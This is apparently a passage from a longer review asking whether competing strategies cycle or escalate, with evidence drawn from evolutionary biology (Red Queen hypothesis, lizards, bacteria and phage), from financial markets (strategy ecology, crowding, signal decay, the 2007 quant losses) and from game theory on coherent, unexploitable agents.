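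A defence can create a weakness if attackers can turn it against the agent it protects. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) pitted attacking and defending programs against each other over eight generations, in one run with a driving system and one with a humanoid robot. In the fifth and sixth generations, attackers began to target the newest defence. The driving trials did not test the attacks without the defence, which would have shown whether the defence caused the weakness. The humanoid trials did, but they scored only attacks that disrupted an undefended robot, which would exclude any attack that worked only because of the defence.

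## What does evolutionary biology show about cycles and arms races?

Biologists have found both cycles and arms races, sometimes in the same pair of species at different times. The best evidence for cycles comes from parasites and their hosts. A few sets of direct competitors also beat one another in a cycle, including three kinds of male lizard and three strains of laboratory bacteria. Most competitors that ecologists have tested form a ranking instead.

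### The law of constant extinction

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law." According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms. He found that among related organisms, such as mammals or ammonites, a lineage's risk of extinction did not depend on how long it had existed.

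Suppose 10% of the surviving species in some group die out every million years, whatever their age. Half are gone after about 6.6 million years, and half of the rest after another 6.6 million. A species that has lasted 20 million years faces the same 10% risk over the next million years as one that has just appeared. In contrast, an 80-year-old person is more likely to die within a year than a 20-year-old.

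*Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) cites evidence that modern mammals are as likely to die out as their ancestors were 200 million years ago, which is puzzling if natural selection keeps making species better adapted. Van Valen proposed that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are adapting too. When prey become faster, their predators go hungry until they also become faster. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis and compared it to a zero-sum game in which "no species can ever win and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers".

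In *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, Žliobaitė (2024) tested the law of constant extinction on fossil mammal species. An extinction risk that stayed constant with species' age fitted best in 16 of the 19 orders (groups such as rodents or primates) with enough data. Among the close relatives of humans, older species seemed more likely to die out, though this may be because researchers have divided the fossils into too many species.

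Sea creatures fit the law less well. *The Red Queen Revisited* (2008) reports that in most periods of the marine fossil record, older genera (groups of closely related species) were less likely to die out than younger ones. Genera might become tougher with age, but the pattern could also arise if each genus's toughness never changed, because the fragile ones die out first. Suppose 100 fragile genera each have a 50% chance of dying out in every period, and 100 tough ones have a 10% chance. The average risk is 30% in the first period. By the fourth, most of the fragile genera are gone and the average risk has fallen to about 16%.

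Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, built a model on this idea. Each genus gets a fixed toughness when it appears. At each extinction, the model adds a random amount to every genus's toughness, then removes the weakest genera, as many as the fossil record shows were lost. The model's survival rates for genera of different ages correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. Letting all genera grow tougher, or weaker, at a constant rate did not noticeably improve the fit.

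This is consistent with Van Valen's view that lineages don't become safer as they age, but not with his claim that extinction risk is independent of age. The model also gives every genus the same rate of change, so it could miss gains in some genera that losses in others cancelled out.

Other explanations fit similar curves. In neutral theory, no species is better adapted than any other, and young species die out more often because they start out rare. PaleoSynthesis' *Age-dependent extinction* reports that this theory closely fits the lifespans of an ancient group of plankton. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, replies that a good fit proves little. He adds that the Red Queen hypothesis also allows for higher extinction among young species, for instance because they usually occupy small areas. If so, extinction curves are poor evidence of whether species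 are in an evolutionary race, and biologists have to observe rivals adapting.

### Arms races, fluctuations and chases

The term "Red Queen" first referred to Van Valen's theory and now also refers to cycles between hosts and parasites, as *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system* describes. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three ways in which two species can keep adapting to each other.

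| | What decides an encounter | What selection favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalation** | Which side has more of some trait | More of the trait on both sides | Camellias with thick fruit walls and weevils with long snouts |
| **Fluctuation** | Whether the attacker's type matches the victim's | Whichever victim type is rare | Freshwater snails and parasitic worms |
| **Chase** | How closely the two sides match on many traits | Victims that differ and attackers that follow | Pine cones and the beaks of crossbills, which eat the seeds |

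Escalation between adversaries is called an arms race. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs argued that the side under stronger selection may pull ahead, which they called the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses only misses its dinner. Brockhurst and colleagues expect such unequal contests to sustain less mutual adaptation than contests between hosts and parasites, in which both sides usually have a lot to lose.

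An arms race can also stop, either because one species dies out or because both reach a point where the drawbacks of increasing the trait further outweigh the benefits. Brockhurst and colleagues cite signs that wild parsnip and the webworms that eat it have gone through phases of de-escalation, in which defences weaken again.

Fluctuating selection produces a cycle even with only two types each of host and parasite. Suppose parasite 1 infects only host 1, and parasite 2 infects only host 2. When host 1 is common, parasite 1 spreads. Host 2 then does better because few parasites can infect it. As host 2 becomes common, parasite 2 spreads, which favours host 1 again. Neither host type is always best, and old types can return because they never quite disappear.

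Some biologists use Red Queen dynamics to explain sex. Asexual animals can multiply faster because every individual bears young, but their offspring are genetic copies, which are easy for parasites to infect once they are common. Sexual parents keep producing rare combinations of genes. Brockhurst and colleagues report that parasites in natural populations have adapted to common host types and then reduced their numbers. Critics doubt that parasites evolve quickly enough in most species to explain why sex is so widespread.

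Competitors are less likely than parasites and hosts to keep adapting to one another indefinitely. Two bird species that eat the same seeds may evolve different beaks and end up eating different seeds. They then no longer compete much, so selection to adapt to each other weakens. Brockhurst and colleagues call this a general tendency, which conflicts with Van Valen's original idea that every kind of rivalry keeps species evolving in response to one another.

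### Three kinds of male lizard

The side-blotched lizards of California are the best-known example of a cycle among competitors. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of finding mates. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females, partly by taking territory from blue males. Yellow males look like females and mate secretly with females in orange males' territories. Blue males guard their mates closely, which keeps yellow males away. Orange therefore beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange.

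Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described the game in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996). Using field data, they calculated that each type could spread when rare and that another could invade it when common. The shares of the three types rose and fell over six years in the field, as their model predicted.

Six years is a short record for a cycle that takes several years to complete. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) reports yearly counts from the same population for 1990 to 2013, along with an experiment. In 1999 the researchers released laboratory-bred young on three other rock outcrops, making a different colour most common on each. Orange accounted for 52% of the colour genes on one outcrop, yellow for 56% on another, and blue for 44% on the third.

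They then estimated how well each type does against the others, using a version of the replicator equation that moves one generation at a time. The estimates confirmed the cycle of best replies, but they also showed that each type does worst when it is itself common, which is not true of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers.

| When nearly all males are orange | Offspring per yellow male | Offspring per orange male | Offspring per blue male |
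|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary rock-paper-scissors** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Each type does worst against itself** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the same numbers apply, with the colours rotated, when blue or yellow is common, a small departure from equal shares grows by about 4% a generation in the ordinary game. In the other game, it shrinks by about a quarter each generation because both rare types gain on the common one, so the population would soon settle at equal shares if nothing disturbed it.

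The fitted model also has a stable mixture of the three colours, yet it reproduces the observed four-to-five-year oscillations. Chance probably helps to sustain them. In the model without weather, a colour predicted to make up a third of the population next year typically misses that figure by about 10 percentage points. Adding weather and population density reduces the typical error to about 8 points.

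The experiment supports a role for both competition and weather. The four populations started with different mixtures of colours, and Friedman and colleagues conclude that each colour's success depended on how common the others were. But within ten generations all four populations were oscillating in step, which the researchers attribute to their shared climate. Hot summers limit how long young lizards can be active, and may affect some colours more than others.

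The lizard population can cycle without any individual having cyclic preferences. Friedman and colleagues treat throat colour as inherited, so in their account the population changes because some males leave more sons than others. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) have since identified the genetic basis of the colours in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*.

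Not all other lizard species with several colours play this game. An experiment found that selection could drive rapid cycles in the European common lizard. In the common wall lizard, however, *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* reports no evidence that the colour types differ in how they use space or behave socially and sexually.

### Bacteria that poison one another

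Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make a poison called colicin, which kills sensitive strains. Resistant strains survive the poison and outgrow the producers, because making colicin slows growth. Resistance also slows growth, so sensitive strains outgrow resistant ones, and the three types form a cycle.

In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew all three strains together on plates and in shaken flasks. On plates, the bacteria stayed where they grew, and all three strains survived when the researchers preserved the pattern while moving them to fresh plates. In the flasks, the producers soon killed off the sensitive strain, and then the resistant strain outgrew the producers. The same kind of loss occurred on plates when the researchers scrambled the pattern at each move.

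Strains died out in the flasks, as they did in the finite rock-paper-scissors population described earlier. On an undisturbed plate, strains die out only in small patches. Producers spread into neighbouring patches of sensitive bacteria, resistant bacteria into patches of producers, and sensitive bacteria into patches of resistant ones, so each strain keeps gaining ground in some places while losing it in others.

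The same cycle can preserve variety or destroy it. If every member of a community meets every other, a single winner may remain, and someone who observed the community only afterwards would see no sign that the winner had once been part of a cycle.

### Most competitors form a ranking

Ecologists have looked for cycles in larger groups by growing species in pairs and recording which one wins. Logan Higgins and colleagues did this with 20 strains of soil bacteria. If coin flips decided the winner of each pairing, about 285 of the 1,140 possible trios would form cycles. The researchers instead found a strong hierarchy with no significant sign of cycles, and the result held in several growing conditions. When they grew many strains together, only the strongest competitors survived.

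Chang and colleagues (2023) ran hundreds of pairwise contests among bacteria from 12 stable laboratory communities. In most pairs one species eliminated the other, and the winners followed a clear ranking, which rules out a simple rock-paper-scissors explanation for how the species had coexisted. Many species could survive in the full community but not alone with one of their neighbours, so other members of the community must have helped the weaker species, perhaps by changing the nutrients available.

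These results may slightly understate how common cycles are. If a cycle among three strains destroys variety in well-mixed cultures, as in Kerr's flasks, then laboratory communities that have already stabilized will have lost some of the strains that could have formed cycles. This explains the soil results less easily, because Higgins and colleagues tested strains that occurred together in nature.

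The 18 species of annual plants that Oscar Godoy and colleagues (2017) studied were less strictly ranked than the bacteria. The researchers measured competition among the plants in the field and used the results to predict the winner of each pair. Fewer than a fifth of the 816 possible trios formed cycles, not far below the quarter expected if coin flips decided each winner. But cycles didn't help the plants coexist. When the researchers removed from their model the differences in how the species used the environment, no trio could coexist through a cycle alone.

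These studies may differ from the *E. coli* example partly because of what the organisms were competing for. If they all need the same food, the one that grows fastest on it will usually win, so growth rate acts like a rating. A cycle needs at least two abilities that matter against different rivals, such as making a poison and resisting it.

### Testing parasites against hosts from another time

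If two species keep matching each other's improvements, a biologist who tests them against each other every year may see no change. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* describes a way around this problem, the time-shift experiment. Researchers store samples of both species as they evolve, usually by freezing microbes, then revive them and test parasites from one date against hosts from the parasites' past, present and future.

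In an invented example of an arms race, each season's hosts resist every parasite that has appeared so far, and each season's parasites infect the hosts of every earlier season. In a second invented example, a fluctuation, the common host is type A, then B, then C, then A again, and each season's parasites infect only the type that was common the season before. The table shows what happens to parasites from season 4.

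| Hosts from | Arms race | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| **Season 1** | Infected | Not infected |
| **Season 2** | Infected | Not infected |
| **Season 3** | Infected | Infected |
| **Season 4** | Not infected | Not infected |
| **Season 5** | Not infected | Not infected |
| **Season 6** | Not infected | Infected |

A researcher who tested only season 4 hosts would learn nothing, because parasites fail against hosts from their own season in both examples. Adding seasons 3 and 5 shows that the species are adapting, but the two columns still agree, and only hosts from more distant seasons distinguish them. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* therefore recommends testing against several points in the past. Real populations contain a mixture of types, so researchers look for a trend in infection rates instead of a yes or no. *Phage-driven coevolution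 reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* treats a steady rise as a sign of an arms race, and a peak or dip in the middle as a sign of fluctuation.

Tseng and colleagues' nine-round Go experiment was a test of this kind, and its results looked more like an arms race.

To show that play is cycling, researchers need evidence that old types return, as type C does in season 6. A falling infection rate against old hosts isn't enough, because parasites chasing hosts through a series of new types would also lose the ability to infect the old ones.

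### Bacteria and phage

Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey (2002) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for many generations with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and found a long arms race. The bacteria evolved resistance to a wider range of phages, and the phages evolved to infect a wider range of bacteria.

Short experiments often show the same trend. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, phages from day 4 had a 0.05% chance of infecting the bacteria, those from day 8 had a 0.4% chance, and those from day 12 had a 1.5% chance. The rise from day 8 to day 12 was not statistically significant. Three sampling dates over eight days are also too few to tell whether the phages would later have lost old abilities.

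Alex Hall and colleagues (2011) followed the same bacterium and phage for longer. The arms race slowed, and overall resistance and infectivity stopped rising. Instead, bacterial types with different resistances kept replacing one another, as did phage types with different targets. Brockhurst and colleagues attribute the change to resistance increasingly reducing the bacteria's fitness.

Defences that slow growth can turn an arms race into a cycle. Suppose each new defence slows a bacterium's growth by 5%, so a bacterium with ten defences grows about 40% more slowly than one with none. If the phages around it can overcome all but two of those defences, a bacterium with only those two will outgrow the one with all ten and take over. Phages that the discarded defences used to stop can then return. An arms race requires each side to keep its old abilities, but bacteria that keep theirs grow too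 slowly to compete.

The environment affects how soon this happens. Brockhurst and colleagues report that the same bacterium and phage have an arms race in a nutrient-rich liquid but fluctuate from the start in soil, where resistance reduces fitness more because food is scarce. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, found that mixing the soil turned the fluctuation into an arms race. They explain that mixing exposes the bacteria to more phages, which favors broad resistance.

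Outside the laboratory, fluctuation may be more common. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes a study of bacteria and phages on horse chestnut leaves. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier. In an arms race, the oldest bacteria should have been the easiest to infect.

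Both patterns can also appear at once. Brockhurst and colleagues give the example of wild flax and the rust fungus that infects it. Across large distances, populations with more resistant plants have more infectious fungus, as in an arms race. Within a single population, the types fluctuate from year to year. In an experiment with roundworms and a bacterial parasite, different genes in the same worms showed different patterns.

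Some results that look like stable coexistence may involve little adaptation. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* notes that in many long-running cultures, the bacteria reached about the same density as bacteria grown without phages, while the phages stayed rare. This makes it hard to argue that the two were still driving each other's evolution.

### Water fleas from the mud

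Water fleas lay eggs that can lie dormant in pond mud for years, and the spores of one of their bacterial parasites survive there too. Each layer of mud therefore preserves hosts and parasites from the same period. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) hatched eggs from different layers and exposed the animals to parasites from their own layer, an older one and a younger one.

The parasites infected water fleas from their own time more easily than those from a few years earlier or later. This doesn't fit an arms race, in which the oldest hosts would be the easiest to infect. Solé considers this an especially good example of selection that favours rare types. The parasites' overall ability to infect their contemporaries changed little over the years, as Red Queen dynamics would predict.

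But the harm the parasites did to an infected animal increased steadily from the oldest layer containing them to the newest. So the study shows one trait with a lasting trend and another that seems to fluctuate. It doesn't directly show old types coming back, although a model of fluctuating selection reproduced the infection pattern.

### The Court Jester

In the examples so far, rivals have changed mostly in response to each other. In 1999 the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky proposed an alternative for longer periods, the Court Jester hypothesis, which holds that large evolutionary changes are mostly responses to unpredictable events in the physical environment, such as shifts in climate. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, as in Hearthstone, where a change caused by the publisher's new rules can look like one the players caused themselves.

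Solé suggests that both ideas may be right, with competition between species dominating over short periods, and climate and the movement of continents mattering more over long periods and large areas. The evidence doesn't fully fit this division, though. He cites a study of land mammals over the past 66 million years that strongly supports the Red Queen, and others that find a mixture of causes.

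The fossil models described earlier don't help settle this. In the model by Tikhonov and colleagues, each extinction has a level of stress, which could come from a new competitor or a cooling sea. Žliobaitė notes that a model of species limited by competition can produce constant extinction whether or not the physical environment is changing.

Brockhurst and colleagues argue that a parasite and host usually interact for only a limited time, until one dies out or the parasite moves to a new host. A new pairing is likely to begin with rapid change in one direction rather than a return to old types. They mention that a human gene associated with resistance to tuberculosis, a disease that emerged in people after they began living in cities, has one of the strongest signs of recent selection in human ancestry.

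Some populations of the side-blotched lizard have lost one or more of the colours. Friedman and colleagues applied their model across the species' range and found that differences in climate could account for these losses. A rock-paper-scissors game may therefore persist in one place and disappear in another, even though the males in both places inherited the same strategies.

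## Do trading strategies in financial markets behave this way?

A trading strategy's returns depend on how much money follows it and on what other traders are doing, so markets resemble the contests described so far. But most of the evidence concerns crowding, in which a strategy's returns fall as more money follows it. Researchers have found cycles among trading strategies in simulated markets, but not yet in records of real trading.

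### Markets as ecosystems

In an efficient market, prices already reflect all public information, because traders profit from any error and remove it by doing so. In 1980, however, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices contained no errors, nobody would earn anything by looking for them, and nothing would keep prices accurate. So some errors have to remain to give traders a reason to correct them.

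The ecological view of markets treats a trading strategy as a species, the money invested in it as the species' population, and these pricing errors as food. Suppose a share worth £10 trades at £9. Value investors, who buy whatever looks cheap, push the price up to £10, which removes the error they were exploiting. Trend followers, who buy whatever has been rising, then push it to £11, which gives the value investors a new error to exploit. Doyne Farmer developed this view in *Market force, ecology and evolution* (2002), and Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis (2004) similarly treats efficiency as an evolutionary process in which strategies spread and decay.

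Farmer found that combining value investors with trend followers can produce booms and busts. Such price cycles don't require a cycle among strategies. In the simulations in *Market Ecology, Pareto Wealth Distribution and Leptokurtic Returns*, a market made up entirely of traders who extrapolate recent returns had regular booms and crashes. With two kinds of these traders, one looking further back than the other, the market switched irregularly between eras in which one kind or the other dominated.

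### A market with three strategies

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with one stock and one bond. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from past dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. Noise traders act mostly at random, with a slight tendency to buy when the stock is cheap. Traders reinvest their profits, so a successful strategy gains a larger share of the market's wealth.

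To see how returns depend on these shares, Scholl and colleagues fixed the shares and averaged many long runs. Each strategy tended to do best when its own share was small, except where trend followers held most of the wealth and prices became unstable. All three earned the same return, about 2.05% a year, when noise traders held roughly 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Buying and holding the stock earned 2%.

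They then measured how extra capital in one strategy changes the returns of each. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) gives ecological terms for the possible results. Two strategies compete if growth in either lowers the other's return, and are mutualists if growth in either raises it. If growth in the first raises the second's return but growth in the second lowers the first's, the second is the predator.

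| Extra capital in | Effect on returns of | Near the balance point | When value investors hold 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend following** | Value investors | +22.4 | −1.9 |
| **Value investing** | Trend followers | +15.2 | +6.9 |
| **Trend following** | Trend followers | −19.3 | −9.7 |
| **Value investing** | Value investors | −10.6 | −0.8 |

A figure of −19.3 means that extra capital worth 1% of the market's wealth lowers the return by about 0.19 percentage points. Near the balance point, each strategy gains when either of the others grows, because that growth creates errors it can exploit. But when value investors hold 55% of the wealth, trend followers prey on them. The same two strategies can therefore benefit each other or be predator and prey, depending on how much money each has.

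Scholl and colleagues also built a food web by removing each strategy in turn and measuring how much the others' returns fell. At the balance point, noise traders are at the bottom, value investors exploit them, and trend followers are at the top. When trend followers hold 80% of the wealth, value investors 15% and noise traders 5%, the web forms a loop in which value investors exploit noise traders, trend followers exploit value investors, and noise traders exploit the excessive price swings that trend followers cause. The strategies then can't be assigned levels, because noise traders would have to be three levels above themselves.

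Loops in the food web are the closest the model comes to rock-paper-scissors. They aren't confined to extreme conditions, since over long periods the simulated market spent some of its time in mixtures with the ordinary ranking and some in mixtures with loops. But a strategy can benefit from another's presence without earning more than the other does, so a loop is weaker than a cycle in which each strategy beats the next. A loop also doesn't imply that the strategies take turns dominating. Scholl and colleagues say that whether financial markets can oscillate in this way "remains an open question".

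### Why balance takes centuries

From most starting points, the model moves, on average, towards the balance point, but individual runs depend mostly on luck. After 200 simulated years, the shares of wealth were often more than 20% away from balance.

Investors can't quickly tell which strategy is better. The usual measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average yearly return (usually after subtracting the return on a safe asset) divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Over *T* years, luck typically changes the measured ratio by about 1/√*T*. Suppose the stock market has a ratio of 0.5 and a strategy has a true ratio of 0.6. The difference of 0.1 is twice the typical effect of luck when 2/√*T* = 0.1, which takes 400 years.

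Scholl and colleagues found that moving money faster towards recent winners did little to speed up the approach to balance. When they made investors respond five times as strongly to results, one of the funds almost always went bankrupt. More erratic noise traders slowed the approach.

### Crowding without a cycle

Suppose a strategy earns 5% a year on a small investment, and its return falls by 0.5 percentage points for every billion dollars invested, because larger trades push prices against the trader.

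| Capital invested | Return | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| **$2 billion** | 4% | $80 million |
| **$5 billion** | 2.5% | $125 million |
| **$8 billion** | 1% | $80 million |
| **$10 billion** | 0% | $0 |

With *K* billion dollars invested, the total profit is *K* times (5 − 0.5*K*)%, which peaks at *K* = 5. A single fund that controlled the strategy would therefore invest $5 billion. Competing funds would invest more in total, because each keeps the whole return on its own extra money while the fall in returns affects them all. If *n* equal funds each invest the amount that maximizes their own profit, given what the others invest, the return drops to 5/(*n* + 1)%. Two funds invest $6.7 billion between them and earn 1.7%, while nine invest $9 billion and earn 0.5%. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2025) uses a formula of this kind for the profit opportunity that remains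 as more traders enter.

This example involves only one strategy, whose returns fall as money enters it and recover if the money leaves. In a payoff matrix, this crowding appears on the diagonal, which gives each strategy's payoff against itself, while a cycle appears in the off-diagonal entries.

Crowding can stop a cycle, because it works like the penalty on common moves that made rock-paper-scissors players spiral in to the equal mixture.

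Both crowding and cycles make a strategy's return depend on how common it is. To tell them apart, one could put nearly all the money into strategy A and compare the returns of B and C with A's. If crowding is the only effect, B and C both do better than A. In a cycle, the strategy that beats A does better than A, and the one that A beats does worse.

### Published signals

Finance researchers have published hundreds of signals that seemed to predict which stocks would outperform. They usually test a signal by simulating a portfolio that buys the stocks predicted to do well and bets against those predicted to do badly. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these signals beyond the periods covered by the original studies. Compared with those periods, returns were 26% lower between the end of the period and publication, and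 58% lower after publication.

Some of this decline comes from overfitting, or choosing a signal partly because it happened to do well in the data examined. The effect of overfitting should appear as soon as the original data end, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting can explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the signals from the publications. Returns also stayed higher in stocks that are hard to trade, as one would expect if traders were removing the profits.

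Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, attribute only 10–15% of the original returns to luck and selective publication. Of the 207 signals they replicated, 74 had results so strong that each would arise by chance only about once in 16,000 attempts. They estimate that returns fall by roughly half in the long run and conclude that most of this decline reflects real changes in the returns investors could expect. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, also found that most signals can be replicated and work in new data from 93 countries.

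In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) asked why some signals fade more than others. They replicated 72 signals and found that Sharpe ratios fell by 43% on average after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in this decline, and signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or dependence on a few observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a signal explained almost none of the remaining variation.

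These results are compatible with those of Chen and Zimmermann. If crowding cut every signal's return by a similar proportion, it would lower the average but would not help predict which signals lost most. The year of publication also fits either explanation, since later researchers may have tried more signals and later traders may have copied them faster.

A comparison with unpublished signals casts doubt on the idea that publication lowers a signal's returns. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 strategies mechanically and kept those that did well in the periods the published studies covered. After those periods, these strategies earned about as much as the published signals. If publication had drawn in enough money to lower returns, the published signals should have done worse than the unpublished ones, unless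 funds had already found the unpublished ones themselves.

Lee argues that a fall in returns can't by itself identify crowding. In the formula above, the return drops from 2.5% to 1% if the number of funds rises from one to four, or if there is still one fund but the 5% opportunity shrinks to 2%. An earlier version of Lee's paper treated returns below a fitted decay curve as a measure of crowding and linked that measure to crashes. The revised paper shows how such a link can arise from timing alone. If monthly returns are random, the worst tenth of months are 1.6 times as common when the average of the last 36 months is negative, because that average includes the bad month itself. The average then has no relation to the next month's return.

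More direct measures of crowding haven't settled the question. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) counted the competing strategies launched in the same category and year, and found that their number had no direct effect on average decay. The sharpest declines came in strategies launched after their category had done unusually well, as one would expect if their sellers had mistaken a good run for a lasting advantage.

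### The losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose stocks by computer reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value. These funds held some stocks and bet against others, so rises and falls in the whole market should have had little effect on their returns.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggested that one or more large portfolios had been sold off quickly, probably because a fund or bank trading desk needed to raise cash or reduce risk. The selling lowered the prices of stocks the portfolios held, and closing their short positions raised the prices of stocks they had bet against. Any fund with similar positions lost money on both sides. Some of these funds then had to sell too, which caused further losses.

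Borrowing made this more dangerous. LeCompte reports in *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?* that Khandani and Lo found that returns declined steadily as assets grew between 1995 and 2007, and that funds needed 4.5 times as much leverage by 2007. A price move that would once have cost a fund 2% of its capital would then cost 9%.

Using transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011) later traced the episode to funds that reduced their borrowing throughout July and to traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell but began withdrawing on 8 August. Their simulations suggest a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. They inferred this from simulated portfolios, not the funds' own records, so the original seller remains a conjecture. On their account, the funds lost money because they had made the same bets,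 not because a rival strategy had learned to beat them.

Similar losses have occurred since. Bloomberg's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied* reports that large Chinese computer-driven funds fell an average of 12 percentage points behind a stock index in the two weeks to 8 February 2024. Many had bought shares in the same small companies, but government intervention also disrupted their models. CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (July 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs note that similar funds had lost a quarter of their gains for the year, with losses on bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market.

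### Machine-learning traders

If many funds train similar models on similar data, they may all find the same signals and crowd them faster. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model a signal that fades by about 1.2% a month on its own, which gives it a half-life of 58 months. When 70% of institutions use AI and their predictions are fairly similar, the half-life in the model drops to 18 months. If every institution uses the same methods, all keep paying for better AI and none earns an excess return, which Meng and Chen call a Red Queen equilibrium.

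The term "Red Queen" fits, since everyone spends more without gaining on anyone else, but the cause is crowding and no cycle is involved. Meng and Chen's tests are also simulations adjusted to resemble real records, so their finding that portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024 describes simulated portfolios.

*Trading with the Devil* (2025) tested a published forecasting model, TimesFM, retraining it every week on the latest year of data. Its Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, which the paper attributes to other traders using similar signals. But the ratio didn't drop suddenly when new versions of the model were published, so the decline may have had other causes, such as changing market conditions.

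*AlphaCrafter* (2026) compared systems in which language models search for trading signals, using data from January 2024 to January 2026. Signals from one system, RD-Agent, lost predictive power in the later periods, while AlphaCrafter, which keeps revising its collection of signals, held up better. AlphaCrafter's developers ran the comparison themselves on past data, and the comparison doesn't show whether other traders caused RD-Agent's decline.

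### Looking for a real cycle

The clearest return to old strategies comes from another simulation. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) simulated automated traders that kept adapting to one another for 1,500 simulated days. Sixty numbers described the traders' combined strategies, and in five of six runs the traders eventually returned to combinations they had used before. One cycle took more than 1,000 days, so a shorter simulation would have missed it. These results show strategies recurring over time, but they don't identify three strategies that each beat the next in a loop.

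None of the evidence from real markets shows a three-way cycle. The studies of published signals and the losses of 2007 are consistent with the simplest kind of frequency dependence, in which a strategy's returns fall as more money follows it. Overfitting and changing conditions also explain part of the decline in returns.

A cycle could exist undetected. Scholl and colleagues note that studies of real market ecology are rare because they require data on who traded with whom, which few researchers can get. Regulators may have access to the balance sheets of all traders in a market, which would let them see how much money follows each strategy.

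They would still need to show that B does best when A is common, C when B is common, and A when C is common. A difference of 0.5 in Sharpe ratio, as large as the stock market's own ratio, takes about 16 years of returns to establish at two standard deviations. If the popular strategy changed every few years, each phase would end before anyone could be confident which strategy did best in it.

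## Can a single agent be coherent and unexploitable when strategies cycle?

A single agent can be both coherent and unexploitable, at least in a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. It can pursue one fixed goal and play a mixture of strategies that no opponent beats on average, even if every pure strategy loses to some other. With more than two players, or when the players' interests partly coincide, the agent can still be coherent but may have no safe strategy.

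When strategies cycle, rivals can keep punishing an agent however often it corrects its mistakes. The argument that cycles prevent selection for coherence also relies on the premise that coherent agents are unexploitable, so if no unexploitable agent appears, no coherent agent does either. This premise is doubtful because it treats losing to a rival as a sign of incoherence.

### Beliefs that justify each move

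A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, does better against every opposing strategy. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) proved that in a finite two-player game every strategy that isn't strictly dominated is a best response to some belief about what the opponent will do.

In rock-paper-scissors, rock is a best response for anyone who expects scissors at least a third of the time and paper at most a third. Paper is a best response for anyone who expects rock at least a third of the time and scissors at most a third, and scissors for anyone who expects paper at least a third of the time and rock at most a third. Every possible belief makes at least one of the three a best response. Three players who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively may therefore all be coherent and all want to win, but disagree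 about what other people will play.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) points out that the lemma depends on letting mixed strategies count as dominating a move. Suppose players may also forfeit a round, which loses 0.1 points whatever the opponent does. No single move dominates forfeiting, because each can lose a whole point. But the equal mixture earns 0 on average against everything, so it dominates forfeiting, and no belief about the opponent makes forfeiting the best choice.

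A strategy can be part of a cycle and still be dominated. A clumsy rock, which works like rock but hands the opponent an extra half point, beats scissors, which beats paper, which beats clumsy rock. But ordinary rock does better than clumsy rock against every opponent, so an agent that can play ordinary rock always gains by switching to it, even while the three ordinary moves keep cycling.

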